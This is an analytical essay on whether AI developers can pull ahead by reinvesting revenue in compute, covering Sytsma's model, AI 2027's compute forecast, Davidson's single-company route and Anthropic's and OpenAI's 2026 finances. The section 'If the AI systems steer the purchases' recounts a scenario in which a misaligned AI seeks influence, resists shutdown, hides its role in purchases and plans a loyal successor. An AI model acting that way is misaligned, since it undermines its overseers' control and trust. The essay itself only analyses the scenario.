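The range for μ has the opposite effect and probably makes reinvestment look weaker than it is. Sytsma chose 0.003 to 0.1 to represent a bloc that spends 0.3 to 10 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) on AI infrastructure each year. But μ governs how fast hardware grows, which depends on spending relative to the hardware a bloc already has. Suppose a bloc's AI hardware is worth 5 percent of its GDP and it spends 1 percent of GDP a year on more. It adds a fifth to its stock each year, and would add two fifths if its income doubled and it kept spending the same share. For this bloc, μ should be about 0.2, whereas Sytsma's approach would set it at 0.01.

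In every draw, μ is no larger than the rate at which the hardware gap decays. With μ = 0.05 and λh = −0.2, a leader whose income stayed sixteen times the follower's would end up with only twice its hardware. If both blocs spent the same share of their income at the same prices, the ratio would probably be closer to sixteen. In Sytsma's equation for slow capital, the gap in ordinary capital does move toward the full income gap.

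If hardware followed the same rule, μ would equal the rate of decay, λh + μ would be zero, and any β above zero would widen the lead. With λx = −0.15, μ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a leader that starts with 1.5 times the follower's income would have about nine times as much after 20 years. Sytsma might reply that λh also covers technology transfer and the follower's deliberate spending to catch up, which would keep the decay faster than μ. That is reasonable, but the count of 80 runs then depends heavily on a range that nobody has measured.

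Sytsma based λh on construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data center. Slow construction therefore protects the leader, because the follower needs longer to catch up. The leader's orders have no lead time in the hardware equation, so the model leaves out how delay hurts a developer trying to reinvest quickly.

### Two blocs, no chip price and no need for human workers

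Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labor perfectly, so a shortage of workers never limits output. In the scarce-hardware setting, this means that doubling a bloc's hardware doubles its effective workforce, which is roughly true only once AI does nearly all the work. While people still do half of it, better and more plentiful AI might raise income only about half as much. In the earlier example, β would then have to exceed 1.05, just above the top of its range, for reinvestment to widen the lead. In an appendix on imperfect substitution, Sytsma similarly finds that the feedback is weaker while human work still matters and approaches full strength as AI takes over. The hardware loop is therefore possible late in automation, but the model gives little reason to expect it while AI does only some of the work.

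The model omits the price of chips. Including it would not change the blocs' shares of the chips, since both would pay a higher price, but it would slow the hardware growth of both because more of their income would go to the chip makers. The model also has a single good and no competition for customers, so a leader never has to cut its price to sell more AI work, as a company would.

The model's assumption that there are only two blocs matters more. A follower that is one country among many could trade, pool its hardware with others or buy AI from a third party. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output. Even if larger economies grew faster, the countries producing the other three quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. To pull ahead alone, a country would need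 more than half of world output and would also have to stop others from copying its technology. A hundredfold lead over one rival would be a much smaller lead over all rivals combined.

Cunningham and colleagues note that income in a model of this kind can mean a country's GDP or a single AI firm's revenue. A small firm can use growing revenue to buy more compute without moving prices much. But they also note that AI developers fund most of their spending with outside investment, so their hardware depends on what investors expect them to earn. This weakens the link from income to hardware that μ stands for when the model is applied to companies.

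## Forecasts of one company pulling ahead, from AI 2027 and Forethought

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, who started the 2019 debate about secrecy, published AI 2027 with four co-authors. Unlike RAND's model of two competitors that reinvest their income, the scenario has dates and a named company. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American developer whose AI systems take over its research and surpass the best humans at every kind of mental work by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors picked 2027 as the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

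One of them, Romeo Dean, worked out the leading company's hardware, income and costs in *Compute Forecast* (2025). Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. The leader's share would rise from about 5 percent at the end of 2024 to between 15 and 20 percent. Its compute would therefore grow about 40-fold in three years. A factor of ten would come from world growth, which the leader would get just by holding its share, and a factor of four from its larger share.

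| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's revenue | $1 billion | $4 billion | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |
| Leader's compute cost | $1.8 billion | $6 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |

Dean describes revenue and compute costs as each growing about threefold a year. From 2025 onward, though, his forecast has revenue growing slightly faster than that and costs growing 2.5-fold a year, so revenue passes compute costs in 2026. By December 2027 the leader's data centers would draw about 10 gigawatts, or 0.8 percent of American generating capacity. In the scenario itself, however, OpenBrain spends more on compute in 2026 ($40 billion) than it earns ($35 billion).

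### How much of the lead comes from revenue

Dean does not divide the leader's gain between revenue and investment, but the figures allow a rough estimate. Until 2026 the company spends up to $2 billion a year more on compute than it earns, and investors have to cover that gap along with salaries. Investors contribute more by paying for the hardware itself. In the scenario, the hardware that OpenBrain uses in 2026 cost about $200 billion. If OpenBrain spent its entire $35 billion revenue on more hardware, it would increase the total value by less than a fifth. Cheaper chips would let it buy more compute with that money, but not nearly enough to triple its compute in a year.

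Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle make up the difference by buying hardware and renting it to the leader. Dean expected the leader to start building its own data centers only in late 2026, and to spend about $90 billion on roughly 6 percent of the world's compute. It would still rent around two thirds of the compute it used at the end of 2027. Before paying staff, its revenue would exceed its compute costs by $45 billion over 2026 and 2027, half of the $90 billion.

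Revenue still drives this growth, but mostly by giving other companies a reason to build compute that a developer can rent. A year's rent is much smaller than the price of the hardware, so a developer with fast-growing sales can rent compute far faster than it could buy it with its own profits. The leader then depends on the hardware's owners, who may also rent to its rivals or compete with it.

Dean's projections also show several AI developers gaining compute share at everyone else's expense, with one of them modestly ahead. For illustration, Dean assumed that OpenAI would stay in the lead and go from 5 to 20 percent of the world's compute. Google's work on AGI would rise from 6 to 16 percent, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from 2 to 12 percent. Smaller American users would fall from 23 to 11 percent, and users in the rest of the world from 18 to 11 percent. Google would not need to outbid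 anyone, because it would use 90 percent of its chips for AGI work, up from about 30 percent, even as its share of the hardware slipped from 21 to 18 percent.

Dean also forecasts that the share of the leader's compute that serves customers will fall from 33 percent in 2024 to 13 percent at the end of 2027, while the share for research experiments will rise from 4 to 35 percent. The compute serving customers would still grow, from about 75,000 H100-equivalents to about 2 million. Revenue would grow slightly faster, so annual revenue per H100-equivalent serving customers would rise from $53,000 in 2024 to about $70,000 in 2027.

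That is less than a tenth of what Shulman thought an H100 could earn, but it depends on a strong assumption about demand. The sales data and the history of computing suggested that doubling output raises revenue by only 7 to 15 percent, but here 27 times the serving compute brings in 35 times the revenue. Dean justifies this by a change in product, from chatbots to "drop-in remote workers" that businesses would pay for much as they pay staff.

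### The forecast's record

Early critics objected that the revenue trend rested on two data points, OpenAI's $1 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024. Dean said the short-term trend came from those two figures, and also drew on work by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write parts of AI 2027. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) sketched how OpenAI could reach a run rate near $100 billion by mid-2027. About two thirds would come from AI agents, whose revenue would have to grow 125-fold in two years, from $0.5 billion to $62.6 billion. The sketch describes what reaching that run rate would require, and is weak evidence that OpenAI will reach it.

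A second objection was that a large sale to a business can take longer to close than OpenBrain's lead over its rivals, which is three to nine months. A customer could begin negotiating when one developer had the best model and sign when another did.

The revenue trend has held so far. OpenAI's run rate passed $20 billion in 2025, against a forecast of $18 billion (Fortune, 2026). FutureSearch put the run rate near $50 billion in autumn 2026 and expects it to reach $63 billion to $68 billion by the end of the year. The best check on the hardware figures is Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which draws on reported spending and the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed.

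| Measure | Forecast | Outcome or latest estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of the world's AI compute in 2025 | about 2.25-fold | about 3-fold |
| Leader's share of world compute, end of 2025 | 9% | 10–15% (OpenAI) |
| Leader's compute spending in 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leader's power use, end of 2026 | 6 gigawatts | 5–6 gigawatts each (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Leader's run rate, end of 2026 | $50 billion | $63–68 billion (OpenAI) |
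| Leader's margin over its closest rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months at the start of 2026 |

Dean's figures for money and hardware were close or a little low, which is good for a forecast based on so little data. The estimates of shares are tentative because they depend on how many chips were running and how developers used them. Kokotajlo's group found slower progress elsewhere. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65 percent of the scenario's, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent.

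The inaccurate figure matters most for whether a single company pulls ahead. At least two companies achieved the expected growth at the same time. Anthropic's revenue passed its compute costs in 2026. It had about 70 percent of OpenAI's power capacity at the end of 2025, and some forecasters expect the two to have equal capacity by the end of 2026. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a later variant of the scenario, OpenBrain's two closest rivals trail it by only one month.

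Epoch AI also worked out how long such growth could last. If the top two developers together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year, they reach about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry. For them to keep quadrupling their compute each year, the world would have to more than double its AI spending annually from about $1 trillion, which would be feasible only if AI were already greatly speeding up economic growth.

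### Davidson's route for a single company

In AI 2027, OpenBrain gets 20 percent of the world's compute by buying and renting it, but needs the government's help to reach 50 percent. The White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to take trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. In an appendix to the 2025 Forethought essay about one country outgrowing the rest of the world, Tom Davidson considered whether a company could go much further without such help.

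The essay's main argument is that after AGI, output can be invested in making more AI and robot workers, so a larger economy would grow faster and widen its lead. Davidson's appendix describes two steps by which a company might pull ahead in the same way.

The company first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It automates AI research before its rivals, which rapidly improves its software, and uses this temporary lead to buy the vast majority of the world's AI compute. It can afford this because its much better demonstrations attract more investment, or because its software gets more out of each chip. Davidson also lists favorable regulation and sabotage of rivals as ways to keep the lead. While the monopoly lasts, perhaps for months or years, the company controls nearly all the world's skilled mental labor.

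Better demonstrations alone would probably not be enough. Under the share rule, buying 90 percent of the new chips costs nine times what everyone else spends. Even if rivals cut their spending to $300 billion a year, the leader would have to spend $2.7 trillion, almost three times what the whole industry spent in 2026.

Software that gets more out of each chip is a stronger advantage because it changes rivals' incentives. If a chip earns a rival less than its market price, the rival does better by not buying it, or by renting out the chips it already has. Something similar happened in 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents owned by its competitor xAI. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for that and part of a second site. A leader can therefore gain compute from its rivals, though they keep some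 of the benefit as rent.

In the second step, the company acquires more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and robots, because mental work alone does not produce goods. It can't buy this much. Davidson puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion, so even $1 trillion a year would buy only about 0.25% of it annually. The company would have to build machines that build more machines before a rival catches up with its AI.

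Davidson generously supposes that the company starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else owns. But Davidson expects capital to double only about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to pass $400 trillion. If it instead started with $140 billion, the revenue Dean projected for 2027, it would have to double its capital about every three and a half weeks to pass $400 trillion in nine months.

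Davidson concluded that the outcome was plausible but unlikely. He later judged it somewhat more likely, because he decided that the relevant starting point was the end of the burst of software progress rather than the arrival of AGI. By then the company's AI would be much better at designing machines, and the company might be able to achieve the necessary doubling time.

### Objections from trade, copying and government

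Dependence on trade makes the second step harder. Davidson notes that no country can make advanced chips by itself without a huge loss of productivity, and a company is even less self-sufficient. It would need suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines print the most advanced chips. A supplier without a close substitute could demand much of the profit, or wait a few months and deal with the second-placed developer. The leader could try to build its own replacement, but that would take months it could not spare.

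Davidson worries less about technology spreading from a company than from a country, because a company can refuse any sale that would help others copy it, while a country's businesses give away its advantage as they compete to sell abroad. But a company needs income from sales to buy hardware, and if it sells access to its model, rivals can train their own models on its answers. Even an announcement can help rivals. Davidson thinks OpenAI's description of its o1 reasoning model made similar systems much easier to build. A company that stopped selling to protect its lead would have to rely on investors, which is close to the hoarding strategy that Christiano thought would make a project fall behind.

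Government intervention is probably the largest obstacle. Factories on this scale could produce weapons, so the government would have strong reasons to step in. In Davidson's scenario, the company lobbies fiercely, fights antitrust cases and makes officials too reliant on its services to disrupt them. In AI 2027, officials worry that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful and set up a committee of company and government representatives to manage it. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off after employees protest. A government that fears a foreign rival may prefer to control the leading company rather than shrink it.

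### If the AI systems steer the purchases

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's managers gradually hand over decisions about what the company buys to AI. By June 2027 they take advice on allocating resources from a model called Agent-3, and they defer to it more as its short-term suggestions turn out well. By September its successor, Agent-4, has significant control over daily operations. Agent-4 is *misaligned*, meaning its training gave it goals its developers did not intend. It tends to seek knowledge and influence and to avoid being shut down, and more compute would help with all of these.

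A misaligned system would face the same prices, rival bids and lead times as a human manager, but it might keep buying after the manager would stop. In the market of 100 chips, where rivals spend 70 and each chip is worth 2 to the leader, a company maximizing profit stops at about 41 chips and keeps a profit of about 33. A system that pursued hardware for its own sake could continue to 65 chips, where the price reaches 2 and the profit disappears. In most industries, owners would notice the lost profit, but investors already fund much of AI developers' compute spending, so they might see the same plan as ordinary ambition.

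Customers, chip sellers, lenders and regulators would each see some of the company's transactions. Lenders would turn down a loan they did not expect the company to repay, and regulators could block a merger or withhold a permit for a data center. These checks limit how much the company can buy, whoever makes the decisions. They are much less likely to reveal that an AI system is making them, because a chip order looks the same whether an executive or a model proposed it, and a seller with no other reason for suspicion would fill it.

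The company would probably approve the model's next proposal readily if buying compute had been profitable for years and the model's earlier advice had been good. Even direct evidence that the model was working against the company might not change managers' minds. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them and ask to stop using it, but the chief executive proposes more training and monitoring so that work can continue at almost full speed. The public learns of the problem from a leaked memo, after internal tests had found signs of it.

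Buying hardware would still be a slow way for such a system to gain power. In the story, only about a month passes between the discovery of Agent-4's behavior and the leak, while new hardware can take a year or more to start running. OpenBrain already controls about 20 percent of the world's compute, and Agent-4 plans to use its research role to make the next model loyal to itself. This plan requires no new chips, so sellers and lenders could not block it by refusing a deal.

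## Anthropic, whose revenue passed its compute costs in 2026

Dean expected the leading developer's revenue to pass its compute costs in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reached that point in the first quarter. It held its initial public offering (IPO) in November, and beforehand it had to publish a prospectus with detailed accounts. Readers can use these accounts to separate the compute that Anthropic's customers paid for from the compute that depends on investors.

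### Revenue and compute costs by quarter

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. Anthropic defines compute efficiency as its revenue divided by its spending on compute and infrastructure. Some of the compute costs in the table come from subtracting one reported period from another.

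| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute cost ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2025 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 |

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its run rate at the end of October was $81 billion, based on 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). If revenue stayed at that rate from October through December, the full-year total would be about $53 billion, more than the $45 billion that Dean forecast for the leading company.

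Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, while compute costs rose 78 percent. From the first quarter to the second, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and compute costs by $2.2 billion, or about $3 of extra revenue for each extra dollar of compute. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs by $4.3 billion, or about $1.25 for each extra dollar.

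Anthropic gave two reasons that matter for the reinvestment loop. It had bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than similar compute under its multi-year contracts (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It had also cut prices and given discounts, which reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The worked example would predict both effects. But one quarter is weak evidence of a lasting decline, because some of the added compute went into models that had not yet generated revenue.

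### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio of 2.08 leaves out every cost except compute. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and had $7.7 billion in other expenses, including salaries, sales and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. It made an operating loss of $567 million. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), the second quarter, with an operating profit of $974 million, was the company's only profitable quarter in seven.

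The ratio also leaves out compute that Anthropic has promised to pay for but has not yet received. It will become a less accurate measure of cash flow as the company buys more of its own chips, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over its working life, while the buyer pays much sooner.

However, the ratio understates how much Anthropic makes from the compute that serves customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts that cost at $2.4 billion. That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Most of the remaining $6.5 billion (40 cents per dollar of revenue) paid for research and training.

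In the round-number example Amodei gave Patel, training the next model cost more than the current one earned, but Anthropic's actual spending on research compute in early 2026 was well below what its current models earned.

Most of the reinvestment therefore goes into better models rather than running more copies of the present ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If it does, its research compute would become more productive without new chips, and its lead would depend less on reinvesting revenue in hardware.

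### What customers pay for, and how easily they can leave

Anthropic charges most business customers by the *token*, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Its Opus 5.5 model costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Usage charges brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79 percent of revenue, and Claude subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

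Coding agents and similar products suit this kind of pricing. An agent fixing a bug may call the model many times to read files, write code and run tests, so a customer can spend far more without adding users. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

This is close to selling AI labor, except that customers pay for the text the model processes whether or not the job turns out well.

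Anthropic's revenue has become less concentrated among a few customers as it has grown. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). In the first nine months of 2026, the top five supplied about 25 percent, and no single customer supplied more than 10 percent. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, together accounting for 74 percent of revenue.

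Anthropic depends on its rivals to reach many of these customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, so enforcing its rules costs it sales.

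Many customers' contracts also let them cut their usage or stop with little or no notice, Kahn reports. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Anthropic is trying to move business customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments by offering lower prices.

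### Why the totals for future compute differ

Anthropic's commitments last much longer than its customers' do. Reporters have given very different totals for Anthropic's commitments, partly because the company kept signing contracts and partly because they counted different kinds of commitment.

| Reported total | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| $518 billion | Contracts with six suppliers, from a draft prospectus that leaked in September |
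| $630 billion | Seven service contracts and equipment leases in the October prospectus |
| up to $750 billion | Cloud contracts and chip leases in the October prospectus |
| about $800 billion | Probably cloud contracts and all the leases in the October prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September |
| $900.9 billion | The same measure in a later amendment |

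Almazora lists the suppliers behind the lowest of these totals. Anthropic would pay about $161 billion to lease chips through Broadcom, $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, up to $84.5 billion to xAI, $31 billion to Microsoft and over $20 billion to the chip designer AMD. These amounts add up to $518 billion. Anthropic owes the Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft payments, which are 80 percent of the total, whether or not it uses the compute. It can cancel most of the xAI contract with 90 days' notice.

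About 70 percent of Tully's $630 billion total, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. Kahn counted at least $475 billion for cloud services in the same prospectus. Adding the Broadcom leases gives $636 billion, close to Tully's figure. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) found $321 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed by the end of June but that had not yet started. Adding all of these leases to the cloud contracts gives $796 billion, which probably explains the totals of about $800 billion from Parekh and Downing. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives another figure.

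EconoTimes found that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total was in contracts that Anthropic could end or that depended on conditions not yet met. About half of the payments fall between 2031 and 2045, partly because some of the power contracts run for 20 years. But the total leaves out contracts without fixed prices, which could add $150 billion to $175 billion.

### From renting compute to buying chips

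Cloud companies have owned most of the data centers and chips that Anthropic uses. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's capital expenditure was $482 million, about 3 percent of its revenue. Global Data Center Hub points out that Anthropic's promise to pay helps the owners finance the hardware. Dean's forecast described the same arrangement.

Anthropic is now buying and leasing more hardware itself. According to Tully, other companies operate data centers dedicated to Anthropic, which in some cases buys the chips and equipment that make up about 80 percent of a data center's cost. It also leases Google-designed chips through Broadcom on five-year terms. Anthropic calls its dedicated infrastructure Anthropic Direct and expects it to replace short-term compute at a lower price.

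Anthropic paid heavily to get compute quickly in the third quarter, when short-term contracts made up about half of its compute costs. Long contracts are cheaper but require the company to guess customer demand years ahead, the risk Amodei described to Patel. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, wrote that Anthropic had used capital efficiently but that moving toward controlling its own compute would test this, according to MarketWatch.

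Much of Anthropic's spending also goes to companies that compete with it. Its contract with Google commits it to pay at least $121 billion for cloud services, even if it uses less. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can spend their profits from Anthropic's contracts on more chips for themselves, so Anthropic's reinvestment helps pay for some of the rival bids it has to beat.

### Money from customers and money from investors

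Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion after capital expenditure. In late May, it raised $65 billion in a single funding round, almost 19 times its free cash flow for the half-year. Parekh reports that it raised $110.8 billion from outside over the whole half-year.

Operating cash flow for the first nine months was $6.6 billion, so the third quarter added about $2.7 billion. Some of this was probably interest on money from investors. If Anthropic earned 4 percent a year on $130 billion, it would receive $1.3 billion a quarter, about half of the third-quarter amount.

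The IPO brought in still more outside finance. Anthropic planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It sold them for $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The price rose on the first day of trading (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

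Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received $91.6 billion from the public sale and $26.0 billion from a private sale to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, the memory maker Micron and an arm of TSMC, the largest chip manufacturer. The two sales raised $117.6 billion before fees, equal to 17 years of free cash flow at the early 2026 rate. Investors received about 8 percent of the company in return.

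Most of the private buyers sell chips or compute to Anthropic or its suppliers, so some of their money will come back to them as payments. Earlier deals worked the same way. Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock and expected to supply over $20 billion of compute. In both deals, the supplier in effect accepts shares for up to a quarter of the price, and Anthropic still has to find the rest elsewhere.

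### How much of the planned compute current income could pay for

Anthropic can put more than its free cash flow toward its $630 billion in contracts, because they will replace much of the compute it already pays for. Free cash flow is what remains after that spending, and at $6.9 billion a year it would take about 91 years to cover the contracts on its own.

A better measure is the revenue left for compute after other costs. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of $2.46 billion before stock-based pay and the donation charge. Adding back the $9.86 billion it spent on compute gives $12.3 billion, or 73 cents of each dollar of revenue. At that rate, the total would be about $49 billion a year.

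Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under its contracts in the 12 months after September 2026. Income at the third-quarter level would cover about 70 percent of that. October's run rate of $81 billion, with the same 73 cents of each dollar available for compute, would cover 83 percent. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year. Third-quarter income would cover 46 percent of that average, and October's 55 percent. To pay for all of it from customers, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $146 billion a year, 1.8 times its October run rate.

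If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, the gap would be about $242 billion. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the IPO raised another $117.6 billion, for a total of about $250 billion. Investors have therefore already supplied about enough for Anthropic to honor the contracts through 2030 without further revenue growth.

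That margin is thin, and it depends on customers staying, other costs not rising and the contracts without fixed prices adding nothing. PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes estimated that Anthropic's value would fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent over $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and its revenue did not keep up, according to MarketWatch. Anthropic would reach that amount if it paid for its existing contracts and most of those without fixed prices before 2031.

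### Is this the reinvestment loop at work?

Anthropic's revenue largely covered the compute it used in 2026. In the first nine months, customers paid $33.2 billion and compute cost $18.8 billion. Operations produced cash over that period, including in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent more on compute than in the whole first half. In 2025, compute cost $7.3 billion and revenue was $4.6 billion, so Anthropic needed investors' money to cover its compute bill.

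Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money so far. By the end of June 2026, it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had $131.7 billion. The unspent money may still have helped, because a supplier is more willing to sign a ten-year contract with a company that has a large reserve.

It is less clear that added compute pays for itself. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic argued that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", in which case more chips would bring in more revenue. In the third quarter, each extra dollar of compute came with about $1.25 of extra revenue. If 27 cents of each dollar of revenue goes to other costs, that is a little less than the $1.37 or so needed to break even. In the second quarter, the extra revenue was well above that level. Cheaper long-term contracts and the models now in training could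 raise the return again, while further price cuts would lower it.

The compute due by 2030 depends much more on money raised before the revenue arrives. At current income, customers would cover about half and investors would have to cover the rest, in the expectation that revenue will keep growing. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, more than 18 times its October run rate, so revenue growth lets it raise far more by selling shares than it could save from the revenue itself. The stock market speeds up the loop while revenue is growing and could slow it just as sharply if growth stalls. In late October, before the third-quarter results, Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion. At that price, the same 8 percent of the company would have raised $23 billion to $39 billion more for compute.

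## OpenAI, which pays for compute with outside money

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had higher revenue than Anthropic until the second quarter of 2026. It has signed contracts for more compute than Anthropic, although its customers pay for less than half of what it spends. Investors, suppliers and lenders pay for the rest, expecting revenue to catch up.

### Revenue, spending and cash burn

OpenAI publishes no accounts. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and that TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) summarizes. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gives the same total for 2025. The 2026 and 2027 figures are OpenAI's expectations, which people familiar with its finances gave to reporters, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate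 doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Cash burn is negative free cash flow.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | 2027 (expected) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion | $35 billion | $105 billion |
| Shortfall | $8.8 billion | $20.9 billion | $45 billion | $40 billion |
| Total spending | $12.5 billion | $34 billion | about $80 billion | about $145 billion |
| Spending per dollar of revenue | $3.37 | $2.60 | $2.29 | $1.38 |

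The shortfall is the operating loss for the first two years and the cash burn for the other two, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

In 2025, OpenAI spent $7.5 billion on serving customers and $5.7 billion on sales and marketing, which together slightly exceeded its revenue. Outside money therefore paid for the entire research and development budget of $19.2 billion. More than half of that budget, $10.6 billion, went to Microsoft, presumably most of it for compute. OpenAI depends on outside money partly because over 900 million people use ChatGPT each week but only about 50 million pay for it.

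OpenAI's revenue rose 18 percent in the second quarter of 2026, to $6.7 billion, and almost 50 percent in the third, to $10 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Between those quarters, the operating loss before stock-based pay still grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, because spending rose by about $4.1 billion and revenue by $3.3 billion. Each extra dollar of spending therefore came with about 80 cents of extra revenue. The cash burn of $45 billion is about 80 percent more than OpenAI had forecast, which implies a forecast of about $25 billion.

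OpenAI's revenue, unlike Anthropic's, will probably not cover its compute costs in 2026. Epoch AI estimates those costs at $15 billion more than OpenAI's expected revenue.

### Why reported run rates differ by $20 billion

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on September 29 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) put it at $50 billion. The figures differ because they count sales through cloud companies differently, not because OpenAI's sales fell.

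Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some sales made through partners. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, and the choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. OpenAI produced the $70 billion figure for investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic.

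An ordinary sales commission can't account for the whole difference. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16 percent of what it earns through them, according to a Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. If OpenAI's partners also kept 16 percent, they would have to sell $125 billion of its services a year to keep $20 billion, and OpenAI's total sales are far below that. Its partners must keep a much larger share of the price, or OpenAI must leave some of their sales out of its revenue.

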